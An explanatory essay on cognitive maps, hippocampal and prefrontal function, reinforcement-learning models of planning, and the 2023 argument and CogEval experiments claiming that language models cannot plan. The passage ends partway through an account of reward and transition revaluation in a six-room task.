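# Cognitive maps, prefrontal control and the claim that language models cannot plan

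## Cognitive maps, planning and cognitive control in brains and language models

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places, states or things connect, which an animal or machine can use to work out routes and relations it has never experienced directly. Planning is choosing a sequence of actions toward a goal by working out their consequences before acting. Cognitive control, also called executive control, is the ability to keep following a goal or rule despite habit, distraction and competing responses. In mammals, neuroscientists associate the map chiefly with the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and control chiefly with the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. From 2020 on, and most explicitly in 2023, some neuroscientists and cognitive scientists argued that large language models, which learn to predict text, have no adequate counterpart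 of either the map or control and therefore cannot plan. Their argument draws on experiments with rats, clinical neuropsychology, the mathematics of reinforcement learning and a few facts about how language models compute.

### Tolman's experiments

Behaviourism dominated the American study of learning in the first half of the twentieth century. Behaviourists held that reward strengthens associations between stimuli and responses, and that these associations explain what an animal does. On this account, a rat that runs a maze well has learned a chain of habits (left at this corner, right at the next), and it should learn them only if running the maze leads to food.

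Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted this. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik reported an experiment with three groups of hungry rats in a maze of many T-junctions. One group found food at the end every day, one never did, and one found food only from the eleventh day on. Until that day, the third group entered dead ends about as often as the rats that never got food. Almost immediately afterwards, they ran the maze as well as the rats that had found food every day. They had evidently learned the layout without a reward, which psychologists call latent learning, and used that knowledge once there was food to reach.

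A rat that shows latent learning might have stored only which corner follows which, so shortcuts are a stronger test of whether it has a map. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to cross a round table and follow one winding path to food, then blocked that path and opened a fan of straight ones, a setup known as the "sunburst maze". As Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains, a rat with only reinforced associations should take the path most like the old one, number 9 or 10, whereas a rat with a map should take one like number 6, which pointed toward the food. More rats took path 6 than any other. Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" for such knowledge in a 1948 paper.

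The sunburst result is weaker evidence for cognitive maps than textbooks suggest. A lamp stood near the food in the original apparatus, so a rat could have steered by the light without a map. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* describes the later findings as far from simple and cites researchers who proposed in 1996 to abandon the concept, at least for mammals. Historians also disagree about what Tolman meant. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) rejects the usual reading of his 1948 paper as a renunciation of behaviourism. Today the case for cognitive maps rests more on brain recordings than on that one maze.

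### From places to relations

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described cells in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. Each of these place cells usually has one location in a given environment. In 2005 a group led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, which adjoins the hippocampus. A grid cell fires at many locations that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor, so a population of grid cells carries information about distances and directions. O'Keefe and the Mosers shared the Nobel Prize for this work in 2014.

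*What is a cognitive map?* (Behrens, Muller and colleagues, 2018) describes how place cells and grid cells behave differently when an experimenter moves a rat to a new box. Place cells reshuffle, so two cells that fire in neighbouring locations in one box are unlikely to do so in the other. Grid cells with the same spacing keep their relations to each other, although the whole pattern may shift or rotate. Behrens and colleagues infer that the grid code represents what all two-dimensional spaces have in common, separately from the sights and smells of any one of them. An animal with such a code does not have to learn the geometry of each new room from scratch.

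Place cells also fire in sequences. *Cognitive maps and schizophrenia* (Nour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that these sequences represent places ahead of a moving animal on its possible path, and that they replay routes forwards and backwards during rest. Some replays join parts of past experience into a route that the rat has never run. This is close to what Tolman thought a cognitive map should do, though the sequences alone do not show that the animal uses them to make choices.

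Tolman never thought of the cognitive map as only spatial, and Behrens and colleagues collect evidence for this view. In one human experiment, participants watched a cartoon bird whose neck and legs changed length, and predicted when it would match one of several target birds. The two lengths define a two-dimensional space, so each change in the bird's shape has a direction. Activity in the entorhinal cortex rose and fell six times over a full circle of directions, as a triangular lattice would predict. The same pattern appears when people move through virtual rooms. In another experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone rose in pitch and released it at a target frequency. Hippocampal cells fired when the tone reached particular frequencies, much as place cells fire at particular places. Nour and colleagues add reports of grid-like activity when people navigate social relations. The human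 evidence is indirect because a scanner averages over very many cells, and nobody tested directly whether the entorhinal pattern in the tone experiment matched that of spatial grids. Still, the wider definition has become standard. *Memory and Planning in Brains and Machines* (Momennejad, 2024) defines a cognitive map as a representation of the hidden relational structure of a task or an environment, which can be a social network as well as a building. Under this definition, it makes sense to ask whether a system that handles only text has a cognitive map.

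### The prefrontal cortex and control

An animal may know a layout and still not act on that knowledge. *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (Miller and Cohen, 2001) gives the most influential account of what else the animal needs. It starts from the premise that pathways in the brain compete to control behaviour and that, other things being equal, the best-established pathway wins. Its example is crossing the road. Pedestrians in most countries learn to look left first, but in England they need to look right. A visitor does this only while remembering that they are in England, and otherwise falls back on the old habit.

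In their theory, the prefrontal cortex maintains a pattern of activity that represents the current goal and the means to achieve it. This pattern sends extra excitation to the pathways that suit the goal, which lets a weak response override a strong one. The Stroop task is the simplest example. A participant sees the word GREEN in red ink and has to name the ink colour. Reading is the stronger habit, so without a bias toward colour the participant says "green". In the Wisconsin card sorting task, participants sort cards by shape, colour or number under a rule that occasionally changes without warning. Patients with prefrontal damage have trouble with the Stroop task, and in card sorting they learn the first rule readily but fail to adapt when it changes.

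Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator, who sets the points but does not handle the trains themselves, and who need not intervene when a train has a clear track. The comparison fits a pattern that neurologists often see after frontal damage, in which patients can still perform the parts of a skill but fail to coordinate them. One patient making coffee stirred it before adding the cream. A good controller must hold a goal steady against distraction but also drop it when circumstances change, and these demands conflict. Damage can impair either capacity, leaving a patient distractible or stuck on an old rule.

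In Miller and Cohen's railway comparison, the hippocampus lays new track and the prefrontal cortex switches between existing tracks. They suggest that planning needs both. Someone who decides in the morning to buy groceries on the way home does not keep the errand active all day. The hippocampus may link the errand to the trip home, which then reactivates the goal in the prefrontal cortex. They left open the details of this interaction and how the system could change a subgoal (the next chess move) while preserving the larger aim (the strategy).

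Evidence from brain lesions is broadly consistent with this division of labour. According to *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*, patients with prefrontal damage often produce disordered sequences of actions when they attempt tasks with several steps, while patients with hippocampal damage have difficulty imagining the future states involved. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) simulated this idea in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*. Their artificial network, which represents the prefrontal cortex, can either act or spend time on a "rollout", an imagined sequence of actions, and it learns when a rollout is worth the delay. *What's going on in our brains when we plan?*, from the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering, describes how the researchers compared the simulation with people's thinking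 times in an online maze and with recordings from rats in a physical maze of the same layout. Both comparisons were consistent with the model.

How the brain computes a plan remains unsettled. Mattar and Lengyel (2022), in *Planning in the brain*, reviewed recordings and behaviour across species and concluded that the brain's planning looks "focused, depth-limited, and serial": it considers a few promising branches, looks a limited number of steps ahead, and takes one possibility at a time. They judged the data insufficient to say more about the algorithm. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) departs even from that outline by proposing a network that evaluates many possible futures in parallel. Separate groups of neurons, all active at once, represent the animal's location now, one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. The connections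 between groups encode the layout of the environment, and reward signals push the whole network to settle on one good path. Artificial networks that the researchers trained on suitable tasks developed the same arrangement, but experiments have yet to establish whether prefrontal cortex works this way. A language model can therefore be compared with a fairly well-supported division of functions in the brain, but not yet with an agreed algorithm for planning.

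### Three ways to choose

Reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how an agent can learn to obtain reward, describes rats, people and programs in the same terms. It defines a task by its states, actions, transitions and rewards. For a traveller on an underground railway, the stations are states, boarding a train is an action, and the transition P(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching station s′ after taking action a at station s. The reward r might be positive at the home station and zero elsewhere. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay.

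A model-free agent stores only how good each action has proved to be in each state, written Q(s, a). After each step it corrects the stored number, for instance by the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

The bracket holds a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ available in the next state. Each update moves the stored value a fraction α of the way toward that estimate, so α sets the speed of learning. The agent can then choose quickly by looking up the stored values and taking the action with the largest one. But it keeps no record of which state leads to which, so Momennejad rules this method out as a model of cognitive maps. The method corresponds to habit and to the stimulus-response learning of the behaviourists.

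A model-based agent stores the transitions and the rewards themselves and computes values from them when it has to choose, using the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward from its best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Because V appears on both sides, the agent has to unroll the equation step by step through the states ahead. With three options at every step, there are 59,049 sequences of ten steps, so practical planners save computation by looking at only a fraction of them.

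The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, lies between these methods. The agent stores a table M whose entry M(s, s′) is the discounted number of visits it expects to make to state s′ after starting in s. Values then follow from one multiplication:

V = Mr, where M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹.

Here V lists the values of all states and r their rewards. T is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the agent's current policy, so T² gives the probabilities two steps ahead, and so on. The identity matrix I counts the present state, and the exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse, to which the infinite sum converges when γ is below 1. Take a corridor that leads from A to B to C and ends there, with a reward of 8 at C and γ = 0.5. The row of M for A is (1, 0.5, 0.25) because the agent is at A now, will be at B in one step and at C in two. The value of A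 is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, which the agent can compute without simulating the walk. The agent also does not need to know T beforehand, since it can learn M directly by correcting one row after each move, much as a model-free agent corrects its Q.

The discount factor also sets how far ahead M reaches. Momennejad argues that the brain keeps several such tables with different horizons, and cites scanning studies in which regions toward the front of the hippocampus and of the prefrontal cortex represent longer stretches of a route. A traveller can thus plan a journey as "flight, then hotel" without going through every street. The states can also be things other than places. In *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language*, Stoewer, Schlieker and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on sentences from an artificial language of about forty words and used it to derive a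 successor table for the words. The table came close to the true one, but the network also expected adjectives after nouns, which the grammar did not allow.

When a reward moves or a connection breaks, what each of the three kinds of agent has stored determines what it can revise without new experience. Psychologists use such changes, called revaluation, to tell the agents apart. Entirely new problems also help to distinguish them. In the experiment reported in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people solved route problems on maps that they could see in full and never saw twice. Model-free learning and successor tables are unlikely to explain their performance, because both need extended learning in the same environment. Describing an unfamiliar network in a language model's prompt sets a similar problem, although the model's training text may have included similar networks.

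### How a language model computes an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens to each position, and another operation transforms the result at each position separately. The network uses the numbers at the last position of the top layer to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the network picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes.

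Each forward pass runs a fixed number of sequential steps. A network with 80 layers runs 80 successive stages of computation to produce the next token, whether the prompt is a question about the capital of France or a long puzzle. A longer prompt adds work within each layer, but that work runs in parallel and does not add sequential steps. The simulation that a model-based agent performs is sequential, because the agent cannot work out where the third move leads before it knows where the second one ended.

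This limit is less strict than it sounds. Squaring the matrix T gives the transitions over two steps, and squaring the result gives those over four, so ten squarings give the transitions over 1,024 steps. A network of fixed depth could in principle use such parallel methods, or retrieve a stored answer. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces such methods.

A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, relaxes the limit in another way. Each token from the top layer is fed back into the bottom layer, so the next pass can build on it. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can therefore carry out up to about 80,000 stages in sequence. The text also serves as memory, since attention can retrieve an intermediate result hundreds of tokens later. These are upper bounds, because a model can write a lot of text without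 using it in the computation. The written steps also need not match what happens in the layers.

At first, developers got such text by asking for it or by putting worked examples in the prompt. A reasoning model learns to produce it during training. The developer starts with a model that has already learned to predict large amounts of text and, usually, to follow instructions. The developer then trains it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing a chain of thought and an answer each time, and the program scores the answers. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. Over many rounds, the chains usually grow longer. In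 the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, not on what the chain looks like. OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed description of its training method with its R1 model in January 2025.

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. The most common way to use more of it is a longer chain of thought, which allows more steps that depend on earlier ones. Another is to have the model answer the same question many times and take the most frequent answer, or the one a separate checker rates highest. This gives the model more chances to succeed where a single chain could already have succeeded.

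Reinforcement learning is both a theory of how animals choose and a method of training language models. The training method just described is closer to model-free learning, since it strengthens whatever led to reward and builds no explicit table of transitions. But the training method does not determine what the trained network computes. For example, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar also trained their network by reward, and it learned when to stop and simulate.

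## The theoretical argument from brain structure to a planning deficit

The claim that language models cannot plan rests partly on tests that models failed and partly on an argument from the way brains plan. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Flexible planning requires a map of how states connect and a controller that uses the map in pursuit of a goal.
2. In brains, the map depends chiefly on the hippocampus and control chiefly on the prefrontal cortex.
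3. Language models have no counterpart of either.
4. Language models therefore cannot plan.

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) came close to making this whole argument in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. They gave eight language models route problems described in words and reported that the models invented connections and went round in loops. They headed one of their closing paragraphs "LLMs need a hippocampus and prefrontal cortex".

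The word "flexible" matters in the first premise because a commuter can follow a habitual route without planning. If roadworks close that route, the commuter has to work out where the alternatives lead. This requires some record of how places connect and some way of keeping the destination in mind while comparing the options. On this reading, the premise nearly follows from the definition of planning, and it leaves open what the map and the controller consist of.

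The second premise has support beyond the lesion studies. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people rapidly replayed possible future paths before a choice, and did so more strongly when planning was more useful. After the outcome, replay favoured paths participants had visited less in the recent past, which suggests that it also preserves memories. Marcelo Mattar, in the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering article, describes the prefrontal cortex as a "simulator" that tries out actions on a map stored in the hippocampus. This is a simplification, because the evidence Badre and Nee reviewed does not support a single controller in the lateral frontal cortex. They describe separate frontal networks that interact. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a controller in a language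 model must be one component.

### What counts as a counterpart

The third premise is ambiguous, because "counterpart" can mean a similar structure or anything that performs the same function. If it means a similar structure, the premise is plausible, because a standard transformer repeats one kind of layer throughout and its designers set no region aside for maps or control. But the conclusion then follows only if planning requires such regions. A car's navigation system is a counterexample, because it uses a stored road network and a search program to compute a new route when a road closes.

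On the functional reading, the third premise is that nothing in a language model functions as a map or a controller, and it follows that the model cannot plan flexibly. But that premise is most of what the argument was supposed to prove, and brain anatomy cannot establish it. Establishing it requires testing the models or examining their internal workings.

The navigation example illustrates what philosophers call multiple realisability, the principle that different physical mechanisms can carry out the same mental function. Functionalists go further and define a mental capacity by what it does, whatever it is made of. Momennejad and colleagues state that they use a functionalist notion of cognitive ability, based on multiple realisability, and that they do not assume language models are "human-like". Their case against planning in language models therefore depends on how the models behaved.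 They use the brain as a source of tasks for testing the models and of components that engineers might add.

Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus*, a preprint by an independent researcher, that structure matters more than a functionalist allows. Areas of the cortex differ in their cell types and in the thickness of their layers, and Seol infers that different computations require different structures. The main example from engineering is the convolutional network, an image-recognition design in which each unit sees only a small patch of the picture. With this constraint built in, such networks learned to recognise images from far less data than later designs needed. The example supports building in structure to save data, but the later designs also learned the task without that structure, so it does not show that the structure is necessary.

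### Three strengths of conclusion

The most modest conclusion is that current models do not plan. Momennejad and colleagues draw this conclusion about the models they tested, saying that the results do not support "emergent out-of-the-box planning ability". "Emergent" means that the ability arose through training without anyone designing it, and "out-of-the-box" means without added tools or procedures. They suggest that the models may fail because they lack a cognitive map, and they acknowledge that various additions can improve a model's planning.

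A stronger conclusion is that language models cannot plan unless engineers add modules for memory and control. The heading about the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex suggests this, but the paragraph beneath it proposes only that practical applications may benefit from such additions and that careful ones might reduce the errors. Seol comes closer to the stronger conclusion. He treats the transformer as a good analogue of the hippocampus that developers have wrongly applied to executive control and working memory, and he wants them to specify a separate executive gate and memory buffer before training starts.

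The strongest conclusion would be that no transformer can plan, whatever its training, but neither Momennejad and colleagues nor Seol assert this. The closest arguments are older ones about neural networks in general, which Russin (2023) recounts in *Compositionality and Cognitive Control in Neural Networks*. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that such networks lack compositionality, the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways according to rules. Gary Marcus argued in 1998 that networks without symbols and rules could not generalise beyond the range of their training examples. Both arguments bear on planning, because a plan combines known actions in a new order, but neither is about transformers, which did not yet exist.

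GPT-4's failure to plan in 2023 is weak evidence about later models with different training. A single language model that plans without added modules would refute both the claim that language models need such modules to plan and the claim that transformers cannot plan in principle. No number of failures could establish the second claim, which would require a proof about what the architecture can compute.

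### Deep learning and the prefrontal cortex

Jacob Russin, Randall O'Reilly and Yoshua Bengio argued for the control half of the argument before the current generation of chatbots appeared. They presented *Deep Learning Needs a Prefrontal Cortex*, a short review with no new experiments, at a workshop on 26 April 2020. The workshop programme, *Bridging AI and Cognitive Science* (BAICS, 2020), lists it under "Blue Sky Ideas" rather than "Research". Russin reprinted the paper in his dissertation.

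The paper matches four weaknesses of deep networks to four functions of the prefrontal cortex. Networks were poor at multi-step reasoning, and the prefrontal cortex holds intermediate results in working memory. Networks often failed to apply known rules to unfamiliar combinations, whereas neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex responded to an abstract rule ("choose the matching picture" or "choose the one that does not match") regardless of which pictures the monkey saw. Programs trained on Atari games coped badly with small changes in rules or layout, and the prefrontal cortex is most important when an animal has to override habits or act in a new environment. Finally, programs that planned at all mostly planned one time step at a time, while people plan in larger units, such as "make coffee".

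The three researchers derive design suggestions from this correspondence. They adopt Miller and Cohen's account of bias toward the current goal, and add that the prefrontal cortex gates what enters working memory and handles only a few items at a time. They regard this limit as partly an advantage, because a serial system can feed the result of one computation into the next and combine steps in any order. They also stress that the prefrontal cortex receives many dopamine signals about unexpected reward, so reinforcement learning probably shapes it.

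The prefrontal cortex is heavily involved in tasks that are new, long or in conflict with habit. Such tasks are hard for most learning systems, so any system's failures may resemble a list of prefrontal functions even if the causes are unrelated. The paper's evidence about machines comes mainly from networks built between 2016 and 2020 for images, games and small artificial languages. The researchers present their thesis as a hypothesis that "may inspire novel architectures", which is a much weaker claim than the one in the title.

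In 2023, Russin himself was more open to what learning could achieve. He wrote that researchers easily underestimate what emerges in generic networks at larger scale. He also separated the question of how human cognition works from the question of what will work in AI, which the argument from the brain tends to merge. Human thought might depend on symbols while machines do well without them, or the other way round. He allowed, too, that networks might lack suitable training objectives or interactive environments, and not only the right architecture.

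### Formal and functional competence

The argument also has to explain why systems that write fluently should be unable to plan. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) offers an explanation by distinguishing formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, from word endings to sentence structure. Functional competence is using language to accomplish things in the world, which also draws on reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of situations. A model that writes a grammatical itinerary but includes a flight from a nonexistent airport has shown only formal competence.

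The distinction between formal and functional competence has a basis in the brain. A network of brain areas responds to language but not to logical or social reasoning. Some people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still solve logic puzzles, compose music and reason about what others think. Mahowald and colleagues observe that models trained to predict words began to do very well on formal competence in the late 2010s. The models were less consistent on functional competence, which often required "augmentations beyond next word prediction". Planning is part of functional competence, which Momennejad and colleagues explicitly say they test.

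*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects to inferring a sharp boundary between language and thought from the effects of brain damage. The two may rely on different mechanisms in adults even if they did not develop separately in childhood, and language may shape thinking in ways that the usual tests of people with aphasia do not measure. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper about claims that such models understand language, finds the distinction useful whether or not one accepts its grounding in the brain. That seems right here. The distinction is a good reason not to infer planning from fluency, but it gives no reason to conclude that a fluent system cannot plan, since one network could acquire both competences by different routes or the same one.

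A more ambitious idea is that models would be better at functional tasks if they separated formal and functional linguistic competence as the brain does. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines how far current models already separate the two internally, and suggests that new architectures or training methods may be necessary if they do not. Even a clear absence of separation would not show that models plan worse because of it, since a network might use some of the same components for language and planning and still plan well.

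### How a transformer resembles a model of the hippocampus

A mathematical result counts against the claim that language models have nothing like a hippocampus. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) compares the transformer with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a neuroscience model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. This neuroscience model moves around a grid of places and predicts what it will observe next. Suppose it encounters a cat, then a dog after going north, a frog after going east and a pig after going south. If it then goes west, it should predict the cat, although it has never gone west from the pig. To do this in a new environment, it must have learned the spatial rule that one step in each of the four directions leads back to the start.

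The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine keeps track of its location with a vector g. After an action a it computes the next location as g(t+1) = σ(g(t)Wₐ), where Wₐ is a learned matrix for that action and σ a nonlinear function. It binds each location to the observation made there and stores the pair as a memory p. A query q then retrieves a sum of all stored memories, each weighted by its similarity to the query:

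qM = Σ (q · p) p.

Attention in a transformer works in nearly the same way. If the rows of G are the earlier locations and the rows of X the observations made there, the two rules for recalling an observation x at the present location g are

x = α(gGᵀ)X in the hippocampal model, and

x = softmax(gGᵀ/√d)X in the transformer.

In both models, gGᵀ lists how similar the present location is to each earlier one. The hippocampal model multiplies these scores by a constant α, while the transformer divides them by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The transformer's softmax function then turns the scaled scores into positive weights that add to one. With three earlier locations and scaled scores of 3, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05, so the network mostly retrieves the observation stored for the first location.

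The match between the transformer and the hippocampal model is close but not exact. Whittington and colleagues derive it for a single step of recall and leave out the nonlinear function that the full hippocampal model applies repeatedly. They also drop two sets of weights, reasoning that training would probably make them constant. They change the transformer in three ways. First, it compares memories by position alone and retrieves only observations. Second, it has access only to the past. Third, it computes each position from the previous one and the action just taken, by the same rule as the hippocampal model, instead of using a fixed code for "first item, second item". When they trained this modified transformer on many environments with the same grid structure, its position codes developed patterns like those of grid cells. Units in its memory resembled place cells and reshuffled from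 one environment to the next.

The equivalence covers recalling observations by location and, once the position code has been changed, tracking location. It does not cover choosing actions, because the network is given each move and has no goal, reward or options to compare. It also does not show that an ordinary language model has a map, because the standard position code reflects only word order. Whittington and colleagues suggest that for language the corresponding structure would be grammar. They also point out that patients with severe hippocampal damage can talk and understand speech, so a transformer may be as good a model of language areas in the cortex as of the hippocampus.

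Momennejad and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect that language models might extract maps from text, but they end by recommending that models be given a component like the hippocampus. Both positions can be right if the architecture can support a map but training had not produced a usable one in the models of 2023. Measurements inside trained networks are more direct evidence on this than the equations are.

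### Control as a product of training

If attention supplies something like hippocampal recall, the argument has to rest on control instead. Several models of the prefrontal cortex treat control as something a network can learn. In *Prefrontal cortex and flexible cognitive control*, Rougier, Noelle and colleagues (2005) showed in a simulation that a network can develop abstract, rule-like representations through broad experience, without a programmer writing in the rules. However, their network contained mechanisms modelled specifically on the prefrontal cortex.

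In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex is itself a learned reinforcement-learning system. Dopamine signals slowly adjust the network's connections over many tasks. Once these have settled, the network can learn a new task quickly through changes in its activity alone, because that activity carries information about recent actions and rewards. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning. It matters for the argument because a fairly general network acquires the fast learning procedure by training on many tasks, without anyone programming it. The proposal concerns recurrent networks, which pass their internal state from one time step to the next, so it does not automatically apply to transformers. It also omits deliberation. Jensen and colleagues note that earlier models of this type generally choose immediately and cannot use more computation to improve a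 choice.

The network that Jensen and colleagues published in 2024 adds that ability. It has 100 recurrent units and searches for a hidden reward in a maze of four by four squares, where the walls and reward change every 20 seconds. A physical move takes 400 milliseconds. Instead of moving, the network can run a rollout, a sequence of up to eight imagined moves based on its own predictions of where each move leads, which takes 120 milliseconds. It then receives the imagined sequence as additional input, along with a prediction of whether the sequence reached the goal. A rollout provides no new information about the maze, so any benefit comes from further computation on information the network already has. After training on eight million episodes, the network used rollouts in about 30 per cent of its steps, and more often where the 94 human participants took longer to think.

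This is good evidence that reward can teach a network when to simulate, but weaker evidence that planning can emerge unaided, because Jensen and colleagues built in rollouts as an option and trained the network to predict the results of its moves. Reward shaped only its decisions about when, how and how much to use rollouts. The human participants also understood the task from written instructions, while the network needed millions of episodes. Both defenders of added modules and people who think a loop and the right training are enough can reasonably cite this model.

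### One pass, a chain of thought, or a harness

Whether the argument succeeds also depends on which system is supposed to do the planning. It might be a single forward pass through the network, a model that writes a chain of thought, or a model inside a harness, which is a program that feeds the model observations, manages its memory and carries out its actions.

The argument from brain structure is easiest to make against a single pass through the network. Russin, O'Reilly and Bengio describe reasoning as reusing computations chosen as the problem unfolds, with each result available to the next step, and observe that a network applies its layers in a fixed order. The fixed number of layers does restrict step-by-step simulation, but it would equally restrict a network with a different anatomy and the same depth. The argument from the brain therefore adds little here to what the theory of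 computation already shows.

A chain of thought gives the same network a loop and a written memory, two features that Russin, O'Reilly and Bengio found in the prefrontal cortex but not in deep networks. The loop resembles the rollout option in the maze network, except that nothing forces the text to be a simulation. Whether a model keeps to the goal, detects a dead end and goes back depends on training, so the third premise becomes an empirical claim about each model. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought could in principle teach these habits. Because it adds no module, its success would count against the view that separate modules are necessary, though it would fit the 2020 paper's emphasis on reinforcement learning. Momennejad and colleagues tested models from before this kind of training became common. They did ask GPT-4 to follow standard search methods in its answer, but the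 gains were inconsistent.

Momennejad and colleagues point out that a sufficiently prescriptive prompt makes a language model execute someone else's algorithm. If the prompt dictates every step of a search, its writer has supplied the planning method and the model has carried it out. A model that finds a suitable method by itself has done more of the planning, even if it produces the same route.

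The problem is more acute with a harness. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, observe that language models can often perform the parts of planning separately but do not coordinate them. A model may propose a move between two unconnected rooms but recognise the move as invalid when asked about it separately. This resembles the case of the frontal patient who could perform each step of making coffee but got the order wrong. Their system, the Modular Agentic Planner, uses different prompts to give one language model several roles. One call breaks the goal into subgoals and another proposes actions. Further calls check the actions against the rules, predict the next state, estimate its distance from the goal and decide when the system has reached it. An ordinary program runs these calls in a fixed scheme and searches a set number of branches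 to a set depth.

If this system solves a problem, the model has supplied knowledge of what each action does, and the program has supplied the order of the search. People who think language models need added modules to plan would predict this success. It would show that the model's predictions are good enough to plan with, but not that the model can plan alone. Harnesses differ widely, though, and some only pass on observations and carry out the chosen moves. When a model reaches a distant goal through one of these, most of the credit for the plan belongs to the model, because the harness has no search procedure.

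## Controlled tests of cognitive maps: the CogEval experiments

The main 2023 tests of cognitive maps and planning in language models came from the CogEval study, which Momennejad and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They were responding to reports of human-like abilities in language models. They thought most of these reports relied on anecdotes or on questions that might have been in the models' training data. Their CogEval protocol is designed to avoid these faults, and researchers can also use it to test abilities other than planning. Researchers following the protocol define the ability, adapt tasks from established psychological experiments, vary the conditions, repeat the measurements and analyse the results statistically.

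### The design

The study covered GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 and davinci-003), Google's Bard, Anthropic's first Claude, a model from Cohere, and two small open models, LLaMA-13B and Alpaca-7B. All predate reasoning models.

Each question described a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) with connections (edges) between some of them. The six graphs came from earlier experiments with people. The simplest was a lobby with two corridors of three rooms each. Another had corridors twice as long, and where its doors led depended partly on chance. A third was a tree of seven nodes. The other three were community graphs of 15, 16 and 21 nodes, in which nodes form dense clusters with few links between clusters. The same graph could appear as numbered rooms, as places in no numerical order or as people who know each other. Momennejad and colleagues call these versions domains, and varied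 them because a model might do better with numbered rooms.

Some of the fifteen task conditions asked for a route of one, two, three or more steps, or for the choice that would earn the most money. In others, something changed after the initial description: a reward grew, a door led somewhere new, a shortcut appeared or a blocked door forced a detour. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, from nearly always the most probable one at 0 to more varied choices at 1. They used 0, 0.5 and 1 because randomness could spoil a precise plan or help a model abandon a bad one. They ran each prompt 30 times at each temperature on the three OpenAI models and once on the others, to which they had no programming access.

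To see which factors mattered, they fitted a logistic regression. The score of a dialogue was the number of items the model got right out of the number possible, and the regression estimates the probability p of getting an item right:

log[p/(1 − p)] = b₀ + b(model) + b(temperature) + b(graph) + b(domain) + b(condition) + interactions.

The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), and each coefficient b multiplies these odds by e^b. In the supplement, Momennejad and colleagues estimate coefficients of 1.25 for GPT-4 and −0.40 for GPT-3.5. The difference of 1.65 makes GPT-4's odds about five times those of GPT-3.5 on the same question at temperature 0. The interaction terms allow a graph to be hard in one condition and easy in another.

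### Six rooms and three kinds of agent

The prompt for the simplest graph describes a walk down each corridor. One goes from the lobby through rooms 1 and 3 to room 5, where a chest holds $10. The other goes from the lobby through rooms 2 and 4 to room 6, where a chest holds $50. The model is then asked which room to choose from the lobby, and the correct answer is room 2.

The reward revaluation prompt then places the player in room 3. They enter room 5 and find $100 in the chest. Next they start in room 4, enter room 6 and find the same $50 as before. The best choice from the lobby is now room 1. In the transition revaluation, the chests keep their original $10 and $50, but the player discovers that room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Room 1 is again the best choice, because it now leads to the $50. In both cases the player learns about the change by starting partway along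 the corridors, without walking in from the lobby.

Agents that had learned the rooms by walking through them would respond differently depending on what they had stored. If the discount factor is 1, values are dollar amounts, and a model-free agent has stored $10 for entering room 1 and $50 for entering room 2. It updates a stored value only after taking the action it belongs to, so new experience in rooms 3 and 4 changes neither value. It therefore keeps choosing room 2 after either change.

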